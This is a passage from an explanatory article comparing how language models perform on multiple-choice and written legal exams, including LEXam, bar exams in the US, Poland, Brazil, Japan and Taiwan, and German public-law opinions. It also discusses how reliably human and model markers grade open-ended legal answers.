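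If the correction worked, the two results would be the same, because Gemini's knowledge of Swiss law did not change between the two versions. The correction assumes that a test taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options. But a model can know the answer for three or four of the five statements, and this partial knowledge helps much more with a short list of options than with a long one.

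Five true-or-false statements have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of answers. The 32-option version lists all of them, so the model can't use the options to rule any out and must judge all five statements correctly to score. If it judges each one correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it succeeds with probability *p*⁵. A score of 35.6% then means that *p* is about 0.81.

The same 81% also predicts most of Gemini's other scores. A model with this accuracy gets exactly one of the five statements wrong about 41% of the time. With 32 options, its mistaken combination is always listed, so it chooses that one. With 4 options, the mistaken combination is listed only about one time in ten. If the model picks the option that differs least from its own combination and breaks ties at random, it still chooses the correct answer in about 73% of these one-mistake cases.

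Summing over every possible number of errors gives predicted scores of 71% with 4 options, 56% with 8 and 44% with 16. Gemini's actual scores were 69%, 52% and 45%, with standard errors of about 2.5 points. The drop in its score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it was guessing on the shorter lists or that longer lists confused it.

The calculation fits the other models less well. For five of them, it overestimates the four-option score by 3 to 8 points, perhaps because a model that misunderstands the stem gets several statements wrong at once. Longer lists lowered these models' scores less than the calculation predicts. The exception is DeepSeek-V3, which scored 58.6% with 4 options, above the roughly 52% calculated from its 32-option score. The extra options may really have made it less accurate, or its score on the short lists may be high by chance.

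An accuracy of 81% per statement is still poor for a lawyer, who would be wrong about one statement in five. Gemini did much worse in public law, where its score fell from 55.2% with 4 options to 12.4% with 32. By the same calculation, it judged about 66% of public-law statements correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Gemini also scored higher on the English 32-option questions (49.6%) than on the German ones (27.6%), but the difference could come from either the language or the subject. The English questions are probably the same as the interdisciplinary ones, since each group makes up 35.6% of the set and Gemini's scores on the two are identical.

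### Does the order of models change?

The gap between scores on LEXam's two formats depends on how many options the multiple-choice questions have. Gemini's open-ended score of 67.4 is about a point below its four-option score and 32 points above its 32-option score. Open-ended answers can also earn partial credit, while a multiple-choice answer with four of five statements right may earn nothing. GPT-5, the best model on the open questions, scored 70.2 on them and only 62.7% on LEXam's main four-option set, although Fan and colleagues write that models "notably struggle" with open questions. Neither score measures how much legal skill the other format missed.

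Rankings are a better basis for comparison because they don't depend on the scale. Among the seven models in the table, the ranking on open-ended questions has a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ranking on multiple-choice questions with 4 options, 0.89 with 8, 0.71 with 16 and 0.93 with 32. Gemini and Claude come first and second every time. The order of the others changes, but many of them are within a few points of each other, and with seven models one or two swaps can change the correlation a lot.

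LEXam's main results cover more models. Twelve appear both in the table for open-ended questions and in the table for 16-option questions, a larger set than the 385:

| Model | 16 options, % | Rank | Open-ended mark | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 41.2 | 1 | 56.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.0 | 2 | 60.3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3 | 3 | 40.0 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.7 | 4 | 51.7 | 3 |
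| GPT-5-nano | 28.9 | 5 | 27.3 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.1 | 6 | 41.3 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.7 | 7 | 32.1 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 21.4 | 8 | 38.5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9 | 9 | 41.3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10 | 10.0 | 12 |
| Apertus-70B | 11.7 | 11 | 34.7 | 8 |
| Apertus-8B | 7.5 | 12 | 22.4 | 11 |

The rank correlation between models' multiple-choice and open-ended scores is 0.71. The multiple-choice results separate the strongest models from the weakest, but they can mislead someone choosing between two models in the middle. GPT-5-nano beat Gemma-3-12B by 14 points on 16-option questions and lost to it by 14 points on open-ended ones. Both gaps are many times larger than the standard errors, which are about 1.5 points for multiple choice and half a point for open-ended questions.

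GPT-5-nano is a reasoning model, meaning its developer trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. Among the conventional models, Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4 have the best 16-option scores. Phi-4 beats Gemma-3-12B by more than 6 points in that format but scores below it on open-ended questions, where Llama-3.3-70B only matches Gemma-3-12B. Llama-3.3-70B's lead on the 16-option questions is partly due to which models were tested, because ten conventional models did better than it on open-ended questions and nine of those, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, are missing from the 16-option table.

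GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the highest 16-option scores in the full table, both about 52%, but neither has a score for open-ended questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lead on open-ended questions but have no 16-option score in the main results. LEXam therefore can't show whether the same models would lead in both formats.

The two formats also cover different mixes of courses, which could explain some of the changes in rank. Private law accounts for 43.5% of the open-ended test questions but only 11.5% of the multiple-choice ones. About 92% of the multiple-choice questions concern Swiss law, compared with 63% of the open-ended ones, which also draw on courses in legal history, philosophy and international law. A model with little knowledge of Swiss criminal law but good general writing would do better on the open-ended questions even if the format made no difference.

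Public law shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Models did relatively well on the open-ended public law questions and badly on the multiple-choice ones. But some of the open-ended questions come from courses such as religion and law or the philosophy of law, where general knowledge helps more than it does with the details of a Swiss tax statute.

Some differences do come from how the questions are worded. All the models did worse when a 16-option question asked which statements were incorrect rather than correct, and the small models then scored at about chance. A lawyer who can tell true statements from false ones should find both versions equally easy, apart from the occasional slip.

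### Taking the options away

Other researchers have removed the options from the same questions, though most of this work is not about law. Chandak and colleagues, who ran the options-only experiment on MMLU, propose a method called answer matching. The model sees only the question and answers in its own words. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same thing as the correct option.

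They first tried this on competition mathematics problems, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. They used Scott's π to measure each method's agreement with the program's marks. It is 1 when two markers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a small model as the matcher. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements it marked the model correct when its free answer was wrong.

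Chandak and colleagues also asked the model to judge each option separately as true or false, which is close to what LEXam's 32-option questions require. The average score was about right, at roughly 50% compared with 52% for answer matching. But π was only 0.43, because the model often passed questions that it failed in its own words, and failed others that it could answer.

The rankings also changed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma-3-27B dropped considerably without the answer options. Some models tuned for conversation, such as GPT-4o mini, moved up. Chandak and colleagues find this plausible because people mostly use such models for free-form answers.

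Gemma's results show that such shifts do not carry over from one test to another. The 27B model lost ground on MMLU-Pro without options, but a smaller Gemma model did much better on LEXam's open-ended questions than on its multiple-choice ones. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had models write questions in both formats from the same three documents and also found Gemma-3 models surprisingly strong on the open-ended ones. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that does badly without options on one benchmark will also do badly on legal work.

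MMLU-Pro includes law, but probably few of its law questions were kept when the format changed. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single correct answer and made sense without their options. This removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics. Answer matching does not work when several different answers are correct, so it could not be used to mark the memo about Lena's scooter. It could be used to mark a short legal question with one answer, such as how many years a creditor has to sue.

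### How models use the options

Models also seem to reason differently when they can see the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks in several versions, including one where the model reasoned while seeing the options, one where it saw only the question, and one where it reasoned about the question before seeing the options.

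They measured how much the options helped with a formula that takes account of guessing. If *A* is the score with *k* options and *F* the score without any, the gain is

E = (A − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

A model that gets 90% with four options and 70% without any has a gain of 0.65 − 0.525 = 0.125, so about 12 or 13 correct answers per 100 questions come from the options rather than from skill or blind luck.

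Most large models scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason over the options. The gain was usually larger for reasoning models, though o3, which got 77% without options, could not have gained more than 23 points. One innocent explanation, that a model works out an answer, finds it isn't listed, and picks the nearest one, accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. The rest came from other uses of the options, such as working backwards from them or eliminating implausible ones.

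Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were still a good guide to performance without options, provided that models reasoned before they saw the options. Adding more and harder distractors did not reliably stop models from finding answers from the options alone. When models were shown the options without the questions, reasoning models beat chance on MMLU-Pro by more than conventional models did on the original MMLU, after adjusting for the number of options.

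Law plays a small part in these results. MMLU and MMLU-Pro both contain law questions, so law contributes to the finding about options without questions. The 30 to 40 points come only from questions whose free answers a program could check, mostly numbers, formulas and short phrases. Raman and colleagues give an example of a legal question that does not qualify. It asks whether a state court should look to federal or state law to decide the effect of a judgment, and each option gives both an answer and a reason. A program can't check whether a model has given the right reason in its own words. The test shows that models can exploit options, but the size of the effect in law remains unknown.

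### Reordered options and "none of the above"

Even reordering the options can change a model's answers, though it should make no difference to a taker who knows the law. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) examines methods that remove this effect, such as having the model score each option separately. These methods can leave accuracy almost unchanged. A model's score on one ordering is therefore noisy, but not necessarily too high.

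The order of the options can matter more when several may be correct, as in the NextGen bar exam. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test of "select all that apply" questions, reports that a single shuffle of the options raised most of its measures of bias, including bias towards certain positions and towards choosing too many or too few options. LEXam avoids part of this problem by balancing the position of the correct answer across the test.

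Another common change replaces an option with "none of the above", so that eliminating the wrong answers is no longer enough. In the experiment by Sánchez Salido and colleagues described earlier, accuracy roughly halved when this option replaced the correct one. Raman and colleagues made this change in only some questions, and accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points in most models. When given the options without the question, the reasoning models chose "none" 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggests they often treated the task as a trick question.

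The exact wording of an answer option can also change a model's score. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on school mathematics questions whose correct answer was always the last option. The model got 32% right when that option read "None of the above" and 17% when it read "Something else", although the mathematics was the same in both versions. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones are probably less sensitive to wording.

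Stronger models still score lower on some set-answer formats than on others. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a way of managing projects. The models averaged 94% on questions with one correct option, 88% on questions with several and 88% on true-or-false questions. After correction for guessing, the true-or-false result is only about 75%. Each format had only 32 questions, and the questions differed between formats, so some of the difference in scores may come from their content. But the pattern fits with LEXam's results, where judging a statement without a short list of options was also harder.

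Legal test makers could use the third version from Raman and colleagues, which doesn't need a lawyer to mark it. For the four-option question about Lena, a tester would give the model the ordinance and the facts and let it reason to a conclusion before showing it the options. A model that had reasoned that Lena put nobody in danger would have to choose the wrong option or abandon its argument. A reasoning model could still reconsider once it saw the options, but it would gain less by doing so if "none of the above" replaced the correct option in a quarter of the questions.

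## Do models that pass the multiple-choice part of a professional exam also pass the written part?

Professional exams, unlike LEXam, have a pass mark, which examiners set as the standard for practising law or sitting as a judge. Many of these exams have a multiple-choice part and a written part. Researchers have given them to language models since 2022. Models that did well on the multiple-choice part have sometimes passed the written part and sometimes failed it badly. Much of the difference seems to come from how old the models were and who marked their writing.

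### GPT-4 and the US bar exam

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave GPT-3.5 only the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, the MBE. With the best prompt they found, it got 50.3% of a practice exam right, while students averaged 68%. Training it further on 200 practice questions made it worse. They predicted that a language model would soon pass, and GPT-4 did so within months.

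In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of GPT-4 on the whole Uniform Bar Examination. It got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions (the MBE) right and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and performance tests, for a combined score of about 297 out of 400. The passing score is 266 in New York, and 270 is enough in the vast majority of states that use the exam. Neither half has a minimum score, so a strong MBE result can make up for weak essays.

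OpenAI gave no source for its claim that GPT-4's bar exam score was around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the claim roughly matched a percentile chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the same score ranks much higher among February test takers.

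Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups, using official statistics and assuming that scores follow a bell curve for the two groups of first-time takers:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

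GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam (the MBE) and 140 out of 200 on the written half. Both scores are above 133, which is half of New York's pass mark. But the written score is above it by only 7 points, and most people who pass do better on the writing.

GPT-4 did worse on the written part of the bar exam than people with its multiple-choice score usually do, though not extraordinarily so. In Albanese's figures, the correlation between the two parts is 0.66. At that correlation, first-time candidates who matched GPT-4's 79th percentile on the multiple-choice part (the MBE) would average about the 70th percentile in writing, and only about one in six would score as low as GPT-4's 42nd.

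The size of the gap between the multiple-choice and essay scores is uncertain because the essay score is itself uncertain. Martínez reproduced the score on the multiple-choice part (the MBE) but found several problems in how Katz and colleagues had graded the written parts.

### Poland's National Appeal Chamber

The gap was much wider in Poland, where the written part is harder. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the recruitment exam for the National Appeal Chamber, whose members act as judges in disputes about public contracts. Candidates must already be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience in the field. The models had the same questions and time limits as the human candidates, and the official committee marked their work.

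Candidates first answer 50 questions with two or three options each, for up to 100 points. They then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts, also for 100 points. To pass the written part, they need at least 50 points and must make no fundamental error.

| Model | Knowledge test | Written judgment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 37 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 70 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40 | 30 |

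Claude's score of 40 is misleading because its provider limits how fast users can send requests. Claude answered only 30 questions in time and got 20 of them right.

All three models failed the written part, and the committee would have disqualified every judgment for fundamental errors even if the marks had been higher. It is less clear whether any of them did well on the knowledge test. Karp and colleagues call the scores satisfactory, but the committee had expected more than 90. With three options per question, correcting a score of 74 for lucky guesses lowers it to about 61.

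Scores on the knowledge test were also a poor guide to which model could write a judgment. GPT-4.1 and Bielik were two questions apart on the test but 29 marks apart on the judgment. Bielik beat Claude's success rate on the questions Claude had time to answer, but it wrote by far the worst judgment.

GPT-4.1 received 18 of 20 points from the committee for setting out its judgment properly, but 5 of 30 for analysing the facts and none of the 30 for its use of legal provisions. It had also misidentified the legal issue and decided a problem that the facts did not raise. The other two models got no points for legal provisions either, even though a search system gave the models statutes, commentary and earlier rulings, while the human candidates had to rely on memory.

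Claude's judgment reached a largely correct decision on the appeal, but its reasons contradicted one another and cited articles that do not exist. Claude would probably have received full marks on a question that asked only whether the appeal should succeed.

Models did much better on tasks from the same work that had set answers. Before the exam, Karp and colleagues had models extract facts such as filing dates and fees from 101 past cases, and GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time. It could still misunderstand what a case was about, even when it found almost every date.

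### Written exams in Brazil and Japan

More than 100,000 people take each sitting of Brazil's bar exam, and between 20% and 45% of them pass. The first phase has 80 multiple-choice questions. In the second, candidates work out which legal document a client needs, such as a lawsuit or an appeal, then draft it and answer four shorter questions. The pass mark for the second phase is 6 out of 10.

Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, gave four models 21 second-phase papers from exams held in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 7.93 and passed all of them. GPT-4o averaged 6.87 and passed 18. The Brazilian model Sabiá-3 passed 16, and Qwen2.5-72B passed 5.

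These results look much better than Poland's, but a model, OpenAI's o1, marked the answers. Pires and colleagues checked its marking against three real scripts that human examiners had marked. Its marks were close to the examiners' on two, but it gave the third 7.50 where the examiner had given 6.10. If o1 marked every paper too high by that much, Claude would still pass 16 of the 21 after correction but GPT-4o would pass only 9, so Claude's result is fairly secure and GPT-4o's depends on the marker.

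Karp and colleagues describe an earlier Brazilian study with the opposite result. Models passed the multiple-choice phase, but legal specialists judged their written work incomplete, incoherent or procedurally deficient.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested three older models (o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus) on 21 questions from the written part of the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered every question under three different prompts, for a total of 189 answers. Seven law faculty members, one per subject, marked the answers out of 100.

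The average was 25.6. In the real exam, a score below 25 is an automatic fail. The markers rated 5.3% of the answers "good", 9.0% "adequate" and the rest "poor". Without examples or statutes, o3 averaged 29.8 overall but below 25 in three of the seven subjects, including 10.7 in civil law.

Many of the answers also cited nonexistent law or misquoted real law. A law graduate checked every reference and found that 14.8% of the references to statutes and 66.9% of the references to precedents were false. A model has few chances to make this kind of mistake on a multiple-choice question, because the examiners write the options.

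Neither Pires and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues gave their models the multiple-choice part, so their results show how well the models write but not whether multiple-choice scores would have predicted their written performance.

### Thirteen models in Taiwan

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on 16,493 multiple-choice questions and 117 essay questions from the Taiwanese exams. The official marking guides for the essay questions contain 580 points in all.

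Based on published cut-offs, a person would need an estimated score of roughly 70% to 80% to pass the multiple-choice part. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 reached that range, and Qwen3-235B just missed it with 69.1%. In the essays, five models, including these four, reached the standard for becoming a lawyer, about 350 out of 900 in the legal subjects. Qwen3-235B earned the most marks.

None of the 13 models reached the standard for judges and prosecutors, although those candidates answer the same essay questions. That exam weights the subjects differently and admits far fewer people, and the top 3% of candidates scored over 100 points more than Qwen3-235B. The same essays therefore passed one exam and failed the other, so a claim that a model "passed the written part" is incomplete unless it includes how hard the exam was to pass.

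The gap between two models can also differ greatly between the two formats. Qwen3-235B beat GPT-4o by 2.9 percentage points on multiple choice, but got 115 essay points fully right to GPT-4o's 52. Counting only fully correct points exaggerates the essay gap, because GPT-4o got slightly more points partly right. The marking scheme gives 70% to 100% credit for a correct point, 30% to 70% for a partly correct one and up to 30% for a wrong one. If each answer earned the midpoint of its range and all points counted equally, Qwen3-235B would earn about 37% of the marks and GPT-4o about 29%, which is still a much larger gap than on multiple choice.

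### The rank correlation, step by step

Across all 13 models, however, the two formats produce very similar rankings. The table ranks the models by multiple-choice accuracy and by the number of essay points they got fully right. Tied models get the average of their places, so the two models with 160 points, in second and third place, are both ranked 2.5. The last column is the squared difference between the two ranks.

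| Model | Multiple choice, % | Rank | Essay points fully right | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0 | 1 | 160 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5 | 76.7 | 2 | 166 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.9 | 3 | 160 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 4 | 115 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 5 | 52 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama-Taiwan-70B | 63.4 | 6 | 55 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 60.5 | 7 | 21 | 9 | 4 |
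| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.0 | 8 | 53 | 6 | 4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 52.6 | 9 | 39 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 10 | 17 | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.3 | 11 | 17 | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| Llama-Taiwan-8B | 44.9 | 12 | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| Breeze-7B | 39.6 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 20. With 13 models, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 13 × 168, or 2,184, and the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 20) / 2,184 = 0.945

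This is higher than the 0.71 for LEXam's 12 models. Giving partial credit for essay points, as in the comparison of Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o, leaves the figure almost unchanged at 0.94.

### Why the correlation is so high

The 13 models differ widely in general strength. Breeze-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are small models from 2024, while GPT-5.2 was among the strongest models when it came out in December 2025. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The five models with 30 billion parameters or fewer take the last five places on multiple choice and five of the last six on essays. These small models would probably have ranked near the bottom on a translation or arithmetic test too.

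*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies factor analysis, which the bar examiners also used on the NextGen exam, to results from a public leaderboard of general reasoning tasks. One dominant factor emerged, and it appeared to reflect mainly model size rather than reasoning ability.

Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size affects several separate abilities, and those abilities, plus some measurement error, produce its scores. This approach removed the dominant factor and was better at predicting scores on tasks it had not seen. Nobody seems to have applied it to legal exams, but the same reasoning applies to them. Part of the 0.945 comes from general strength, and the figure alone cannot show how much comes from legal skill.

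General strength can link models' multiple-choice and written scores, as shared training does for law graduates. If general strength accounts for 94% of the variation in each format's scores and the remaining variation is unrelated between formats, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.94. Among models of similar strength, it might account for only 20%, and the correlation on the same tests would then be 0.2.

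The Taiwanese figures follow this pattern. For the five models from GPT-4o to Nemotron, which placed fifth to ninth on multiple choice, the rank correlation between multiple-choice and essay scores is 0.3. For the top three it is zero, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on multiple choice but tied for last of the three on essays. Correlations from so few models are very imprecise, but a buyer choosing between close rivals has to make this kind of comparison.

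With 16,493 multiple-choice questions, the standard error of each score is less than half a point, so Qwen3-235B's lead over GPT-4o is real. More questions would make the estimate of that lead more precise, but they would not show how the two models write.

The lowest-scoring models show that multiple choice hardly tests the ability to write a long, coherent answer. Llama-Taiwan-8B got 44.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, only a few percentage points behind GPT-OSS-20B. In the essays, it often broke down and repeated itself, and it left out 470 of the 580 points. Chen and colleagues note that this weakness had not been apparent in the multiple-choice results, where a model only has to name an option.

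Llama-Taiwan-8B also did unusually well when Chen and colleagues had models predict the outcomes of 535 criminal cases from the facts. It came within three months of the actual prison term 57% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute this to court judgments that Llama-Taiwan-8B had memorised in training. General strength matters a great deal, but special training can still make a weak model better than a strong one at a particular legal task.

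### Different questions, markers and prompts

The two parts of an exam usually cover different law, so a gap between a model's scores on them need not come from the format. The Taiwanese multiple-choice questions come from exams for 18 professional fields, including the police and the civil service, while the essays come only from the exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors. All the models got the same 290 multiple-choice questions wrong, most of which concerned obscure laws, such as the one that sets up the National Palace Museum. A model could lose marks on such questions without being any worse at the law tested in the essays.

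The written parts also differ in how much law they give the candidate. A US performance test supplies the relevant law, a Japanese essay question mostly does not, and the models in the Polish study could search for it. Comparing the level gap in one country with the gap in another is therefore risky.

Who marks the writing may matter even more. Human experts marked the models' work in Poland and Japan, where the results were poor, while other models marked it in Brazil and Taiwan, where some models passed. Law faculty in Japan gave a version of GPT-4o between 16 and 18 out of 100, depending on the prompt, and o1 gave a version of it 6.87 out of 10 in Brazil. The exams differ in language, law and difficulty, so the markers can't account for all of this gap. They probably account for some of it, since GPT-4o gave at least 85 out of 100 to all three of the judgments that the committee in Poland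 had failed.

In Taiwan, the two models used as judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also among the models tested. They gave the highest total to Qwen3-235B, so there is no obvious sign that they favoured themselves. But human examiners marked the human candidates, which weakens any claim that a model matched the people who passed.

Prompts can change how models rank as well as their scores. In Japan, o3 scored 29.8 and Claude 3 Opus 22.3 when both received only the questions. When the prompt also included sample answers and the relevant statutes, Claude 3 Opus rose to 37.1 and o3 only to 30.5. In the US study, Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 the parts of each essay question one at a time, because this produced more detailed answers. Human candidates have to divide their time and attention between the parts.

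Multiple-choice scores also depend on how the model is set up. On the Polish knowledge test, GPT-4.1 scored 72 from memory and 74 with the search method the team chose after it had worked best on earlier exams. A simpler search of the statutes that also used the answer options would have raised the score to 84.

### What newer models do

The models in the US, Polish, Brazilian and Japanese studies all date from 2025 or earlier. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, some much newer, on German public law. Its 81 cases come from a University of Passau course that prepares students for the state exam, and the university does not publish them. For each case, the model writes a complete legal opinion. The facts run to about 900 words and cite four legal provisions on average, while the course's own solutions average about 7,000 words and cite 52. The model therefore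 has to find most of the issues and the relevant law on its own.

Three model judges compared each opinion with the course's solution and marked it out of 100:

| Model | Mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 |

The two leaders scored more than 23 points above every other model, and the median score was about 30. The same judges marked all 32 models on the same cases, so differences in marking standards cannot explain a gap this large. The poor results in Poland and Japan are therefore weak evidence about what the strongest models can write now, but better evidence about smaller and older models. Law firms may still use some of these because they are cheap or can run on the firm's own computers.

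These marks do not show whether Claude Opus 5 would pass the German exam. The judges gave the course's solution 100 and the solution to a different case 0, but nobody has shown what mark a passing student would get on this scale. No human examiner marked the models' opinions, and Claude Opus 5 ran through different software from the other models, with extra standing instructions.

The benchmark includes a memory test with set answers, though no multiple-choice part. The models had to recite 100 legal provisions that the solutions often cite, and a program measured how closely each answer matched the official text. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the marks for the opinions. As in Taiwan, much of this reflects general strength, since a general index of model ability had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the marks. But when Zubaer and colleagues controlled for the index, the correlation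 between recitation and writing was still 0.75, so knowing the statutes seems to go with good legal writing for reasons beyond general strength.

However, when Zubaer and colleagues gave seven models the statutory provisions that each solution cites, the models' marks rose by only 2 to 6 points. On the multiple-choice part of the Korean bar exam, supplying the right precedents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 23 points. The exams and models differ, but the contrast makes sense, because in a multiple-choice question a model may lack only the rule, while in an opinion it must also decide which issues the rule bears on and argue each of them.

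Recitation scores also did not distinguish the two models that wrote the best opinions. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 74.9 on recitation and Claude Opus 5 scored 74.5, but Claude's opinions scored 9 points higher. Mistral Large scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash on reciting the provisions, 56.5 to 50.8, but its opinions scored 6 points lower.

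## Can open-ended legal answers be marked reliably?

A low essay mark can mean that a model wrote a poor essay or that the marker was unusually strict. Multiple-choice marking avoids this ambiguity, which is a large part of its appeal. Written answers are a good alternative only if different markers give the same answer similar marks.

### One answer, three kinds of mark

*LexRubric* includes a model's short answer to a question about who has the first claim on the money from selling a car. The owner mortgaged the car to B, who registered the mortgage. The owner later handed it to C as a pledge, a form of security in which the lender holds the property. D repaired the car and kept it because nobody paid the bill.

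The answer ranks D first because a repairer who lawfully keeps a car over an unpaid bill has a lien, which generally outranks a mortgage or pledge. B comes second because B registered the mortgage before C received the car.

An expert who gives a whole-answer grade scores this with one number. She might choose 7 out of 10, because the order is right and the reasons are sound but the answer cites no statute. A colleague who expects lawyers to cite the statute might choose 5.

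With a rubric, the marker checks separate items. Legal experts wrote the items for this question, and a model judge decided whether the answer met each one:

| Item | Points earned |
|---|---|
| States that a lien arises by law and ranks first | 8 |
| States that B's mortgage predates C's pledge, so B precedes C | 8 |
| Gives the full order: D, B, C | 10 |
| Cites Article 456 of the Civil Code on liens | 0 |
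| Cites Article 415 on mortgages and pledges | 0 |
| Cites Articles 403 and 429 on when each security takes effect | 0 |
| Sets out conclusion, legal basis and application clearly | 0 |
| Warns that the real order depends on complete records | 0 |
| Penalty for ranking the lien below the others | 0 |
| Total | 26 |

The answer missed three items because it left out article numbers. It probably missed the item on structure for the same reason, since that item includes the legal basis. An expert grading the answer as a whole might have counted all four misses as one fault.

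A marker can also pick the better of two answers. Suppose another model cites every article but ranks B above D. Most lawyers would prefer the first answer, because a client who relied on the second would get the order wrong. Choosing is quick, but the choice doesn't record the marker's reason or whether either answer is good enough. Researchers can use the Bradley-Terry model to turn many such choices into a scale. If one answer wins three out of four comparisons with another, its estimated strength is three times the other's.

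### How far experts agree

Nagl describes a 1968 American experiment in which 17 law professors all marked the same set of essays with no guidance on scoring. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three professors would have a reliability of about 0.81.

In a German study, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 beginners' exam scripts on the legal scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is the pass mark. They had a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, partly because a few grades are likely to be extreme with so many markers. If the grades follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen markers would differ by about two points on average, which could still decide whether a weak student passes.

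For LEXam, the Swiss law exam benchmark, Fan and colleagues had three lawyers mark 50 answers from 0 to 10. The lawyers worked independently after brief instructions. Fan and colleagues report three averages:

- The correlation was 0.70. It shows how far the answers that one lawyer marked high were also the ones that another marked high, and it ignores any constant difference in strictness.
- The mean difference was 1.95 points. This is the typical gap between two lawyers' marks for the same answer, such as 5 and 7.
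- The weighted kappa was 0.49. Kappa, like Scott's π, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The weighting squares each gap, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

Suppose one lawyer scores four answers 3, 5, 7 and 9, and another scores the same answers 1, 3, 5 and 7. The correlation is 1, the mean difference is 2 and the weighted kappa is 0.71.

Kappa equals the correlation when two markers have the same average and spread their marks equally widely. LEXam's lawyers had a correlation of 0.70 but a kappa of 0.49, which suggests that they differed in strictness, in how widely they spread their marks, or both. If strictness were the only cause, one lawyer's average would be about 0.9 standard deviations below another's. The lawyers agreed more on which answers were better than on what marks to give them, so their marks are a safer guide to the order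 of models than to the size of the gaps between them.

Point schemes narrow the differences between markers. In a German public-law mock exam that Nagl reviews, the spread of grades was 5.25 points among markers without a scheme and 2.94 among markers with one.

Agreement is higher still on questions with short, definite answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, two raters who had the official answer and the relevant law reached a kappa of 0.88 on whether a model's answer was correct. But such questions raise few of the disagreements that make legal essays hard to mark.

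### Model judges in Switzerland and Poland

Fan and colleagues also tested whether their panel of three model judges could replace a lawyer. They set aside each of the three lawyers in turn, averaged the other two lawyers' marks for each answer, and checked whether the panel or the lawyer set aside came closer to that average. The panel came closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

This test favours markers who are neither strict nor generous. If one lawyer is strict and another generous, both will often be far from the average of the others, and a panel that marks between them can come closer to that average without understanding the law any better. The result does show that the panel's marks resemble a typical lawyer's at least as closely as another lawyer's do. That is good enough for many comparisons of models, but it doesn't show that the marks are right.

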